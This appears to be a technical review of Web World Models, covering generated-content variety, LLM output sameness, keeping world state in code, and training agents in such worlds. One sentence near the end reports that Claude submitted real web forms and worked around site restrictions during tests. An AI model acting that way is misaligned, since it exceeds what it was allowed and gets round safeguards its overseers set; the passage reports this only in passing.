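A world can have more places than anyone could visit and still be monotonous. Feng and colleagues write that the galaxy atlas generates "diverse semantic content" and support this with ten figures. Ten figures are too few to show this, because a galaxy with only ten kinds of planet could fill them without a repeat.

The toy galaxy used earlier to explain hashing has five biomes and four hazards, so it contains 5 × 4 = 20 kinds of planet. Replacing its 1,000 seeds with 64-bit ones would not add any more kinds. If all kinds are equally common, a visitor who picks planets at random has a 56% chance of seeing a repeated kind within the first six. Seeing all 20 kinds takes about 72 planets on average.

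Adding fields quickly raises the number of possible kinds of planet. If each planet also had between 0 and 49 moons, there would be 1,000 kinds. But few visitors would notice whether a planet has 37 moons or 38. A language agent that reads the planet's data can tell them apart, but it has no reason to act differently if moons affect nothing. A better measure of variety is the number of places that a visitor would recognise as different, or that would lead an agent to act differently.

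### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

A generated world can be endless without seeming varied. Kate Compton, a game developer and AI researcher who worked on the 2008 game Spore, calls this the problem of "ten thousand bowls of oatmeal". You can easily pour 10,000 bowls in which every oat lies in a different position, but nobody eating them will care. *Practical procedural generation (for everyone!)* (Cross, 2017) reports a talk in which Compton said that a few distinct items are worth more than a nonillion (a 1 followed by 30 zeros) that players can't tell apart. Her rule of thumb was to ask, "Would you write fanfic about this generated object?" Trees don't need to pass this test, because players don't mind repeated trees.

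For Spore, Compton looked through as many generated planets as she could and kept a list of the seeds that produced good ones, which was faster than writing a better algorithm. The developers of a Web World Model could do the same for the planets that visitors see first, though not for an endless galaxy.

emshort.blog's *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (2016), by the game writer Emily Short, argues that generated text needs a connection to what the player does. Otherwise the player "will soon realize that it is decorative and start looking past it". In Short's game *The Mary Jane of Tomorrow*, a robot's speech reflects what the player has taught it. A robot that has read about cowgirls starts speaking in a funny accent.

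By this standard, the galaxy atlas may lack variety. A planet's hazards change the briefing, but the paper describes no way for them to harm a visitor. *AI Spire* is more likely to be varied, because a new card changes the next fight and the card's value depends on the rest of the deck.

One of Short's readers partly disagreed. They found *Annals of the Parrigues*, a generated text with no interaction, more engaging than touring the planets of Spore or No Man's Sky, perhaps because it dealt with culture, history and relationships. This is only one person's impression, but it gives some hope for a world made mostly of prose.

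Developers can also make a world more interesting by removing options, as *oatmeal spice* (2026) recommends. If every galaxy contains all five biomes, they all look alike. Limiting each galaxy to two biomes gives ten possible pairs, and moving from a galaxy of ice and desert to one of oceans and jungle feels like arriving somewhere new.

### Measuring a generator's variety

Expressive range analysis, which Smith and Whitehead introduced in 2010, is a standard method for studying variety in generated game content. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) describes it as a way to visualise what a generator can produce and assess its variety and quality. Researchers generate many examples and score each on a few measures, such as how hilly and how forgiving a platform game level is. They then plot the scores as a heatmap, where bright areas show what the generator makes most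 often and dark areas show what it rarely or never makes.

A heatmap of biome against hazard would quickly show if a galaxy was so badly seeded that its ocean planets never had storms. But an empty area isn't always a fault. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) shows a heatmap of Super Mario Bros. scenes, sorted by six features that each scene either has or lacks. Some of the 64 combinations never appear because the features depend on each other. For example, no scene can require a long jump without requiring a jump.

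The result also depends on which measures are used, and *The Right Variety* (2023) is about how to choose them. The toy galaxy's heatmap would be perfect, with all 20 combinations equally common, but visitors would soon be bored. For a Web World Model, the measures also need to cover features of the text, such as how threatening a briefing sounds or what kind of story it begins.

### Why more seeds don't help

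A seed doesn't change the model's probabilities, so adding seeds samples the same distribution more thoroughly but can't widen it. If the model names a planet's founder "Elara" with a probability of 0.2, about 200 of every 1,000 seeds will produce an Elara, and a billion seeds will produce about 200 million.

The example is realistic. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. With an ordinary prompt, a model's most common name belonged to more than a fifth of its characters on average, and Elara and Elias were frequent favourites. To measure repetition, the researchers calculated the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

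SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i, and N is the total number of characters. The average was 7.3%, the same as for a list of only about 14 equally common names.

Anyone who has the generator and a planet's seed can recreate the planet, so the planet can't contain more information than the two together. If the seed has 64 bits, the rest of the planet's information must already be in the generator. *Recomposing Procgen*, a dissertation from the University of California, Santa Cruz, starts from a similar observation, that all the information in a generator's output was first put into the generator. Rabii and Cook (2023) proved a more general relationship, between the number of things a generator can make and the complexity of the most complex one, in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*.

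Web World Models have an advantage here, because a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text and so contains far more information than the noise functions and word lists of an older game. But much of that information may not appear in the worlds it generates.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame part of the problem on human raters, whose preferences companies use to train their models. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to find the more typical text more helpful. If several answers are equally good, training on such ratings changes their probabilities as follows:

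p_trained ∝ p_base^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

In this formula, α is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and β is how strongly the training keeps the model close to its original form. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability towards answers that were already common. For example, if three stories start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a γ of 4 changes these to about 87%, 11% and 2%.

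In one family of open models, the diversity of poems was 45.4% before such training and 10.8% after the preference stage. An earlier stage, in which the model imitated example answers, had already caused much of the drop.

### How similar are the answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests adapted from real chatbot conversations. They had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times, with settings that allow plenty of randomness. A separate program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing.

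In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs were still above 0.8.

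For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests, but any two answers to the same request will be closer than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some sameness, but less than the raw scores suggest.

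Counting ideas is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither study shows how often people would make that comparison if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small survey of people but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

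These experiments repeat a single prompt, whereas a Web World Model sends different facts for different planets. The results therefore apply most directly to planets of the same kind. A visitor who opens 1,000 planets in the toy galaxy will see about 50 of each kind, which is also how many answers Jiang and colleagues collected from each model for each request.

### Widening the output

The simplest remedy is to vary the facts in the prompt. Kreminski gives the example of an image generator that returned little more than a stereotype when prompted with "cat pirate". More detailed prompts gave the model information it would not have supplied itself.

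In a Web World Model, code can add such details automatically. Suppose it also chooses each planet's founding purpose, main export, worst shortage and latest crisis, with ten options for each. The 20 kinds of planet then become 200,000. They could still seem alike if the program only listed the facts, but a language model can connect them. For example, an ocean colony that exports salt and has run out of drinking water suggests a story. This is an advantage over templates, although someone has to write the options, and regular visitors will eventually recognise all ten crises.

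The code should make these choices, because language models are poor at choosing randomly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model, asked to produce digits in given proportions, answered 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs.

Developers can also change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, the program prompts the model for several answers, each with an estimated probability, and then picks one. When a model was prompted directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", it wrote three in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing.

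Zhang and colleagues report that creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with direct requests. They also had people rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement comes from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o gave 94.1% of the correct answers when asked for a plain list of up to 1,000 and 92.2% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model did slightly better with the probabilities.

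The standard version of verbalized sampling also lowered the quality of the writing, as judged by another language model. The loss was greater for smaller models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which *Cosmic Voyager* used. Two versions that were more elaborate improved quality in the larger models. Writing five full briefings to use one also takes about five times as many output tokens as writing one. Asking the model for five one-sentence premises, letting code pick one, and having the model write only that briefing would use fewer tokens.

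Neither method prevents repetition across planets, because the model writes each planet without access to what it wrote for the others. Mozo Quesada and colleagues address this for names by keeping a count outside the model. The model writes a story with placeholders and proposes five sets of names, and the program picks a set that avoids overused ones. This reduced the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%, but used 3.3 times as many tokens. A test with three readers found no significant difference in how natural the names felt.

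Simpler instructions worked less well. Telling models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Banning the 20 names each model used most reduced repetition, but the models began to repeat other names, such as "Hemlock" for one Gemma model. The share of English characters whose names appear in official records also fell from 52% to 20%.

With a running count, a planet's names would depend on which planets people had opened earlier, so the program would have to save the names to keep them permanent. For a galaxy, it may be easier to use the hash to pick names from a list of 5,000 suitable ones. This needs no extra call to the model, and any two characters would have only a 0.02% chance of sharing a name.

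### A test with 1,000 planets

Feng and colleagues could measure the variety of their galaxy with an experiment like this:

1. Pick 1,000 planets at random and save the facts and briefing for each.
2. Bypass the cache and generate a second briefing for each planet from the same facts.
3. Replace the names of planets and people with neutral labels, so that a new name alone doesn't count as variety.
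4. Calculate the similarity of all 499,500 pairs of planets, separating pairs of the same kind from pairs of different kinds. Compare both groups with the two briefings for each single planet.
5. Label the main idea of each briefing and count how often each idea appears.

If the briefings for two planets of the same kind are as similar as two briefings for one planet, the two planets are effectively the same planet under different names. The researchers could apply the formula for shared names to ideas as well. If 200 of 1,000 planets had a story about a lost expedition and the other 800 each had a different story, two random planets would share an idea 4% of the time, as often as in a galaxy with 25 equally common ideas.

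They should run the same comparison on template briefings and on texts that people wrote from the same facts. Otherwise, they would not know what counts as a high similarity, which is also the problem with the Hivemind scores.

Readers could then try to tell the planets apart. Each would read one briefing, then see the second briefing for that planet next to one for another planet, and choose which describes the place they read about. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and 400 judgments would measure the true rate to within about five percentage points. Readers should do well when the planets are of different kinds. If they do no better than chance when the planets are of the same kind, the extra addresses add nothing that readers can recognise.

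For language agents, the researchers could ask an agent what it would pack and do on each planet, then count the different plans it makes. The 2,000 briefings would cost about $7.50 at Gemini 4 Hydrogen's current price, so the main expense would be the readers' time.

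## Does keeping the state in code make a generated world more consistent?

Feng and colleagues argue that fully generated worlds are hard to control, but they never compare one with a Web World Model. Other researchers have tested parts of that comparison. Some measured how well a language model can run a world by itself. Others had code run a world while a video model drew it, then checked whether the images matched the world's state.

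### A language model that runs the whole world

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a strong case for generated worlds in *From Word to World*. They trained language models to stand in for five text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and requests to software tools (StableToolBench).

To get training data, they recorded GPT-4o's attempts in the original environments, 40,000 in each of the first three and 70,000 in WebShop. For StableToolBench they used 160,000 existing examples. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the environment's reply to an action. For example, if an agent opens a drawer, the model has to write what the agent finds there. In ALFWorld and SciWorld the model received a full description of the starting state, so it didn't have to predict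 the drawer's contents without that information.

A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the original reply exactly, including whether the agent had completed the task. The table compares one of the trained models with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model that saw three examples in its prompt but had no special training.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
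|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% |

The TextWorld scores are too low, because a reply that describes the right state in different words counts as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also from 2025, and newer models would probably do better from a prompt alone. Even so, a small model that gets 99.9% of replies exactly right seriously challenges the idea that only code can apply rules reliably.

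In ALFWorld, agents' success rates stayed close to their original levels when the researchers changed the layout or introduced new types of room, so the trained models had not simply memorised the rooms.

However, ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld are themselves programs with fixed rules, and the models learned to be consistent from tens of thousands of recordings of these programs running. A model trained this way can be useful when the original program is slow or expensive to run, but someone still has to write that program. The developers of a new fictional galaxy would have no recordings to train on.

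### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of n steps without an error is

P = pⁿ

With 99% accuracy per step, about 61% of 50-step runs are free of errors.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.87% (ALFWorld) | 99% | 94% | 52% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 98.60% (SciWorld) | 87% | 49% | 0.09% |
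| 79.05% (WebShop) | 10% | 1 in 127,000 | Practically zero |

The last column matters most for a persistent world, because a world that many visitors use for months will go through millions of steps, while a household chore may take a few dozen.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. In the one-step test, the model always read a correct history. In a long run it reads its own earlier replies, so if it wrongly describes a drawer as empty, it may keep describing it that way. This makes the table too optimistic. But errors may also cluster in a few difficult runs, which would leave more runs without any. Many errors are also harmless, such as getting the colour of a lamp wrong when the agent is looking for a key.

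Li and colleagues therefore tested long runs directly:

1. An agent attempts tasks in the original environment.
2. The agent attempts the tasks again in the model's copy of that environment.
3. The researchers replay the actions from the copy in the original.
4. They divide the success rate of the replays by the success rate from step 1.

A result of 1 means plans made in the copy worked as often as plans made in the original. Across seven agents, the Qwen copies averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. The Llama copies scored 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76, in the same order. StableToolBench has only one step per task, so it wasn't part of this test.

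These ratios compare success rates and don't count errors. A copy can describe half the house wrongly and still score well if the agent's plan works. The ratio can exceed 1, as it did when GPT-4.1 completed 43.4% of the SciWorld tasks directly but 46.3% when it replayed actions from the Qwen copy.

Some high averages also hide a serious fault. In the Qwen copy of TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task, but only 69.4% of those runs succeeded when replayed in the original game. In the other 30.6%, the copy had rewarded actions that should have failed. A game engine that checks each action would not have let GPT-4o-mini win those games.

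### Where the copies drifted

The copies were less reliable with agents that behaved differently from the one in the training data. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, a copy trained on 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o had a ratio of only 0.49 with GPT-4o-mini. Replacing three quarters of those attempts with attempts by three other models, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised the ratio to 0.81.

A rule in code can block actions the developer has never seen anyone try. If a door needs a key, the same check stops any agent that tries to open it without one, however clever or strange the attempt.

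WebShop was the hardest of the four environments because the model had to make up the search results. When the researchers started the run with real search results instead, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. This is probably the study's best evidence for the Web World Model design, because the model could continue a shopping trip well enough once it had the right products, and a database can store the product list.

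More training also improved accuracy. In the three rule-based environments, accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded attempts. It levelled off after about 70,000 in WebShop and was still rising at 160,000 in StableToolBench.

### Code keeps the facts, a video model draws them

Staying consistent is harder for generated video worlds, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, because they have to keep track of facts using pictures. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as representing the world through generated history and learned memory. If a player breaks a window and walks away, no separate record shows that the window is broken.

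That memory may not last long enough. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026) note in *Code World Model* that video models typically train on clips shorter than a minute, while an event's consequences can take days to unfold. Events that happen off-screen also do not appear in any frame.

In the second half of 2026, several groups tried to solve this by moving the facts into code and using a video model only to draw them. By October the approach was common enough that the survey *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) discussed it as a class of designs.

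Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable World Model*, provide the most useful measurements. Their system works as follows:

1. The user supplies one picture and a written description. A detector finds the people and objects in the picture and puts each in a three-dimensional box with a position, a size and an orientation.
2. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, gives the boxes facts such as health and allegiance. It also writes rules, for example how much damage a shot does.
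3. When the player acts, a small engine applies the rules and updates every character, including those off-screen.
4. Another program works out where each box appears in the camera's view. It marks that area with the character's identity, its category and its direction of movement.
5. A video model draws frames that match the marked areas.

As in a Web World Model, code updates the facts first and the generative model then presents them. Each character keeps the same identity marker, which helps the video model draw the same person when the character steps out from behind a wall.

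The boxes have no arms or legs. When a soldier falls, the engine changes the soldier's state and box, and the video model determines how the limbs move. More detailed figures would give the code more control, but the coding agent would have to specify the movement of every joint.

### Counting the living

To test the system, Huang and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 short combat scenes. Another language model counted the living characters in each of eight random frames from each video. The researchers compared its 400 counts with the engine's records. They also took three frames after each of 50 deaths and checked whether at least one showed a dead character.

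They ran the same scenes on two generated video worlds, LingBot-World-V2 and YUME. Neither accepts boxes as input, so the researchers changed the text prompt whenever something happened, such as a character's death. The last column gives a standard score for how steady the characters look from frame to frame.

| System | Correct number of living characters | Death visible | Steadiness of characters' appearance |
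|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 94% | 98% | 94.7 |
| LingBot-World-V2 | 40.75% | 8% | 81.9 |
| YUME | 32% | 58% | 92.4 |

YUME's characters looked almost as steady as the new system's, but YUME showed the right number of living characters in only a third of the frames. So a smooth, attractive video can still show the wrong number of living characters, and a score for visual steadiness won't detect that error.

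Huang and colleagues built their system on the first version of LingBot-World and compared it with the second, so the large difference probably doesn't come from a better video model. Their system had two advantages, a lasting record of the facts in code and special training to follow the boxes, but the benchmark doesn't measure their effects separately. To find out how much the record contributes, the researchers could give the same trained model the boxes for only the first few seconds, then measure how long it keeps the count right without them.

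The test for deaths is also lenient. If the engine kills the soldier on the left but the video shows the one on the right lying dead, the video still passes, and the count is correct too.

In 24 of the 400 frames, the count from the new system's pictures differed from the engine's record. The judge may have miscounted in some of these, since people in a battle overlap and lie down. In the others, the code had the right number but the picture showed a different one. Unlike an error in a generated world, an error in one of these pictures doesn't change the number of soldiers in the next frame's instructions.

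### A coding agent that keeps changing the rules

Chen and colleagues propose a larger role for the coding agent. In their example, a player assassinates the ruler of a city and leaves. The agent works out what should follow, declares an emergency and writes code for patrols, the succession and the spread of the news. Ordinary code then moves the guards many times a second without calling the agent. When the player returns much later, the city has changed, even though no player was there.

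Code then draws the world with simple shapes in a low-resolution "proxy video". A video model, MiniMax-H3, generates the final video from this proxy and a text description of how everything should look. The proxy has a sixteenth as many pixels as the final video, so it adds little computation. Chen and colleagues trained the model to follow proxy videos on about 5.6 hours of gameplay from Grand Theft Auto V.

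They first considered sending the facts as text, which would have been simpler, but in their experiments with a recent video world model, text did not control movement and camera position precisely enough. The task is easier for a Web World Model because its language model already reads and writes text. It can use "the door is locked" directly and does not have to place the door precisely in a frame.

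The evidence for this system is much thinner than for the previous one. Chen and colleagues show example videos and compare some of them with three other systems, but they report no figures for consistency. The assassination illustrates what the design should eventually do, and they don't demonstrate a city that changes while the player is away.

Users of the prototype also can't play in the finished video. They play in a world of simple shapes while the program records the proxy video, and the video model draws the detailed version afterwards, about five seconds at a time. The coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, started with existing game-engine code and used scenes from existing games as templates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coding agents still struggle to build very complex game mechanisms reliably from scratch.

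### Can a wrong picture change the facts?

Chi and colleagues explain why this division of labour should help over long periods. Their engine calculates the next state from the current state and the agents' actions. It never reads the picture, "so rendering errors cannot accumulate in the state".

A wrong picture doesn't change the record, so the engine supplies the correct facts again for the next picture. The locked door in a Web World Model had the same protection.

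The argument follows from how the system works, so it doesn't need experimental support. Chi and colleagues note one exception: pictures can affect the facts through the actions that agents choose. If the video model draws a bridge where the engine has none, an agent may drive onto it, and the engine will correctly drop the car into the river. The facts remain consistent, but the car is in the river because the picture was wrong.

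The pictures are less protected than the facts. The video model uses its own earlier frames to keep colours and textures steady, so visual errors can build up even when the facts are right. In 30-second runs with an earlier training method, surfaces developed repetitive patterns and scenes lost detail. The new method kept the detail in the examples Chi and colleagues show.

A language model that receives only the current facts can't build up errors this way, but it may leave out the guard's red beard. Sending it the old description preserves that detail, along with any mistakes.

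Code also can't protect facts that it doesn't pass to the model. Chi and colleagues' video model receives the shapes of objects but not how they turn. A plain round wheel has the same shape whether it spins or stands still, so the video may show it at rest while the engine has it spinning. Shape doesn't include colour or material either, so an object may change colour after it has been out of sight for a long time. The equivalent mistake in a Web World Model would be to store that a bridge is unsafe but leave this out of the prompt.

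### Saving what the model invents

*Code Plans, Diffusion Renders* (Fang, Shao and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether facts in code are enough to keep a place looking the same. In its system, coding agents build a plain three-dimensional world and a video model paints it. The program then projects the painted colours back onto the walls and objects. When the visitor looks at a wall again, the video model receives the wall with its earlier colours and only has to fill in the parts it hasn't painted yet.

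Without this step, the score for keeping subjects steady fell from 96.3 to 84.6, and the score for matching surfaces from frame to frame fell from 91.1 to 84.9. The code supplied the layout either way, so the difference came from saving the details that the model had invented. The galaxy atlas similarly saves the text of its briefings. However, these scores cover single videos, and a visitor who returns a week later would be a harder test.

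Fang and colleagues also compared their full system with three generated video worlds. It was slightly more consistent than the best of them, scoring 88.7 against 86.3 for three-dimensional structure and 91.1 against 90.0 for matching surfaces. If a visitor just wants to look around a building where nothing happens, a good generated video world may be nearly as consistent.

Code seems to help more when something changes out of sight. In one demonstration, the camera turns away from a glass being filled by a tap, then turns back. In the new system, the water had risen by then, because the code had kept adding water. One of the other systems drew a nearly motionless stream, and another failed to update the water level. This is only one example, and the researchers chose it, but it tests what code is supposed to be good at, which the standard scores mostly don't measure.

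### A system closer to a Web World Model

*WorldStream* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in much the same way as Feng and colleagues do. The model plans each piece of an endless landscape by filling in a schema, and ordinary code builds the terrain, roads, houses and plants. The browser displays the result, and no video model is involved. When the visitor moves on, the program deletes the finished landscape to free memory. It keeps the plan, the seed, any changes and the version of the generator, and uses them to rebuild the place when the visitor returns.

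The program stores the model's decisions, so the model doesn't have to make the same ones twice. This also avoids the problems with seeds and retired models.

A landscape plan can fit the schema and still not make sense. The model gives a probability to every permitted option for each part of a plan. In a test with 100 sets of these probabilities, choosing the most probable option for each part produced a plan that broke at least one rule in 63 cases. For example, a plan might ignore the water or put incompatible land uses next to each other.

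An invented example shows how Ma and colleagues fix this. Suppose the model gives one area a 60% chance of being a city and a 40% chance of being a suburb, and gives the area next to it a 70% chance of being forest and a 30% chance of being a suburb. A rule forbids a city next to a forest.

| First area | Second area | Combined score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Forest | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | No |
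| Suburb | Forest | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Yes |
| City | Suburb | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | Yes |
| Suburb | Suburb | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | Yes |

The most probable options, taken separately, are a city and a forest. The program rejects that pair and picks the suburb and the forest, the best combination the rule allows. The actual system also gives extra weight to smooth transitions between neighbouring areas.

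With this method, all 100 plans satisfied the rules, which was partly guaranteed because the program accepts only plans that do. More informatively, a valid plan existed every time, whereas the model's separate top choices formed one only 37% of the time. *AI Spire* could use a similar search to choose cards that are fair together.

Visitors can also change the landscape by typing requests. The system interpreted 76 of 80 test requests correctly. Most of the errors were about scope, such as whether a visitor wanted to change the current area or one further ahead. When the system misinterprets a request, the program will preserve a change that the visitor didn't ask for.

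Ma and colleagues don't report how often a place came back correctly after a visitor had changed it and left. They note that their test of requests "does not isolate a complete edit–evict–revisit cycle". That rate is the most important missing number, because the system is mainly supposed to make places persist.

### How far do these results apply to text?

None of these experiments measured how often the prose in a Web World Model contradicts its code. The 94% for combat scenes is a poor guide, because a language model can write "three soldiers" far more easily than a video model can draw exactly three living ones. But text can also express things that a picture can't, such as that the door has been locked for years or that the guard is lying. Each such remark could contradict a fact in the code or invent one that the code doesn't contain.

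The experiments suggest that the rules need to be in code as well as the facts. A program could keep a table of who is alive but still let a neural network update it. Huang and colleagues point out that MASS, another 2026 system, works this way, so a wrong prediction can go straight into the stored state.

Researchers could compare the two designs directly by running a text adventure, such as a TextWorld game, in two versions. In one, a language model would decide what happens and describe it, while in the other, code would decide what happens and the same model would only write the descriptions. An agent would play 100 games of 50 steps in each version, and the researchers would count wrong facts, descriptions that contradict the facts, and actions that fail because the agent relied on such a description.

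The version with code should have no wrong facts in its records unless the program has a bug, but its descriptions might still mislead the agent fairly often. If they did, the agent could lose as many games as before, even though the world's records were consistent. A third version that prints the facts beside the prose would be easy to try.

### The price of writing the rules

The main drawback of this approach is that somebody has to decide how the world works. Chi and colleagues built their worlds one at a time and concede that "someone still has to write them". Coding agents can do much of this work. In their system, an agent builds a scene from a picture or a description, views it from several cameras, checks for objects that collide or hang in the air, and fixes any it finds. Chi and colleagues also want automatic checks on whether a world is worth practising in, such as whether an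 agent practising there can see enough to solve the task.

Rules in code also limit what can happen, as they do in *AI Spire*. If a player holds a torch to a curtain, a generated world may well show it burning, because the model's training data includes many fires. In code, the curtain burns only if a rule allows it. A coding agent could add that rule immediately, but it would also have to decide whether the curtain rail, the wall and a guard sleeping nearby catch fire.

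Drawing the world in real time also takes computing power that a text world doesn't need. Chi and colleagues' video model needs an NVIDIA H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, to produce about 36 small frames per second. A Web World Model can write a briefing once and show it to every later visitor.

Finally, an engine applies a mistaken rule as consistently as a correct one. If a coding agent wrote a shooting rule that took health from the shooter instead of the target, the combat benchmark wouldn't detect the mistake. The benchmark treats the engine's records as correct, so a video that showed the shooter dying would get a perfect score.

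## Can AI agents be trained and tested in worlds like these?

Feng and colleagues present Web World Models as places where language agents can learn, but they don't train any agents in them. In 2026, other researchers trained agents in related worlds. Some of these worlds run on code, usually with a database, and others are language models that imitate a website or a set of tools. The results suggest what a Web World Model could offer an agent and how much its developers would have to add first.

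### What training requires besides a world

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as including a reward function, which scores what the agent does. A Web World Model has the other parts, such as states, actions and observations, but no reward function.

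A common training method, group relative policy optimization, compares several attempts at the same task:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the reward for one attempt, μ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Training encourages the choices in an attempt if A is positive and discourages them if A is negative. Suppose an agent tries a task four times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for the successful attempt and −0.58 for each failure.

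If all four attempts fail, the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing. The same happens if all four succeed, so developers need tasks that the agent completes only some of the time. They also need a reliable way to check success, because rewarding a failed attempt teaches the agent to repeat its mistakes. They have to reset the world to the same state before each attempt so that the attempts are comparable. Because an agent needs thousands of attempts, developers also need to run many copies of the world at once.

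### A task in the galaxy

Suppose developers use the Galaxy Travel Atlas to train an agent on this task: "Find a low-risk ocean planet no more than three jumps from Velis Minor Node, and report its identifier." The agent has 20 turns. On each turn it can jump along a star lane, read a briefing or report a planet.

| Requirement | What the atlas already has | What developers would add |
|---|---|---|
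| Actions for an agent | A page that a person clicks | Commands such as "jump" and "report", and a record of the agent's position |
| Tasks | Planet types, risk levels and star lanes | The request, and a search for at least one correct answer |
| A check of success | The same facts, in code | A rule that compares the agent's report with them |
| Resets | A hash that restores each planet's original facts | A command that returns the agent to the start |
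| Parallel copies | A galaxy that any machine can recalculate | A separate record for each attempt, and shared briefings |

The check is easy to write because the code can already identify the correct planets. It should accept only one report per attempt. Otherwise the agent could report every planet it passes until one happens to be right, and training would encourage that.

A program can also confirm that the task has an answer. If each planet has four star lanes, at most 4 + 12 + 36 = 52 other planets lie within three jumps, so the program can check them all almost instantly. It should discard tasks with no correct planet and tasks where the starting planet is already correct.

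The agent has no reason to read the briefings if the map displays every planet's type and risk. The developers could hide the risk so that the agent has to read them, but then the score depends on whether the language model described the planet accurately. If the model describes a dangerous ocean planet as calm, an agent that reads carefully will report that planet and get 0, so training will discourage careful reading. The developers could avoid this by having code add the true risk level to every briefing.

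Tasks about the text itself, such as finding the saddest planet, would need people or another language model as judges.

The atlas is easy to reset because visitors can't alter its planets. If agents could burn down villages, the program would also have to delete the changes from each attempt. The briefings should stay the same across attempts at a task, or one attempt might succeed only because its briefing was clearer.

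Running many copies of a world's code costs little, but generating text for each copy may be expensive. Agent World Model, one of the projects described below, ran 1,024 attempts at once for up to 96 rounds of training, with up to 20 turns in each attempt. If the galaxy's program generated a new 500-token briefing on every turn, that much training would need almost two million briefings, costing about $7,400 at the Gemini 4 Hydrogen price used earlier. But the 1,024 attempts cover only 64 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. If the attempts at the same task share saved briefings, each task needs at most 53, and the total cost falls to about $1,200.

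### Why developers want self-contained worlds

Agents could practise on real websites instead, but *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is slow because pages take time to load and sites limit requests or block automated visitors. Practice can also do harm. The plain-language summary of *WebWorld* gives the example of a wrong click that submits a real payment. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use, and the company suspended live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

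Success is also hard to confirm on a live site. *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicks "Add to cart". Researchers can see the page change, but they can't check the item, quantity and discount in the shop's own system. People or language models have to judge success from what is visible, which is expensive, and the judges often disagree.

Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that the expense of trying things out now holds agents back. Agents trained with reinforcement learning have done extremely well in games, mathematics and coding, where each attempt costs little, but less well where an attempt requires a robot or a scientific experiment.

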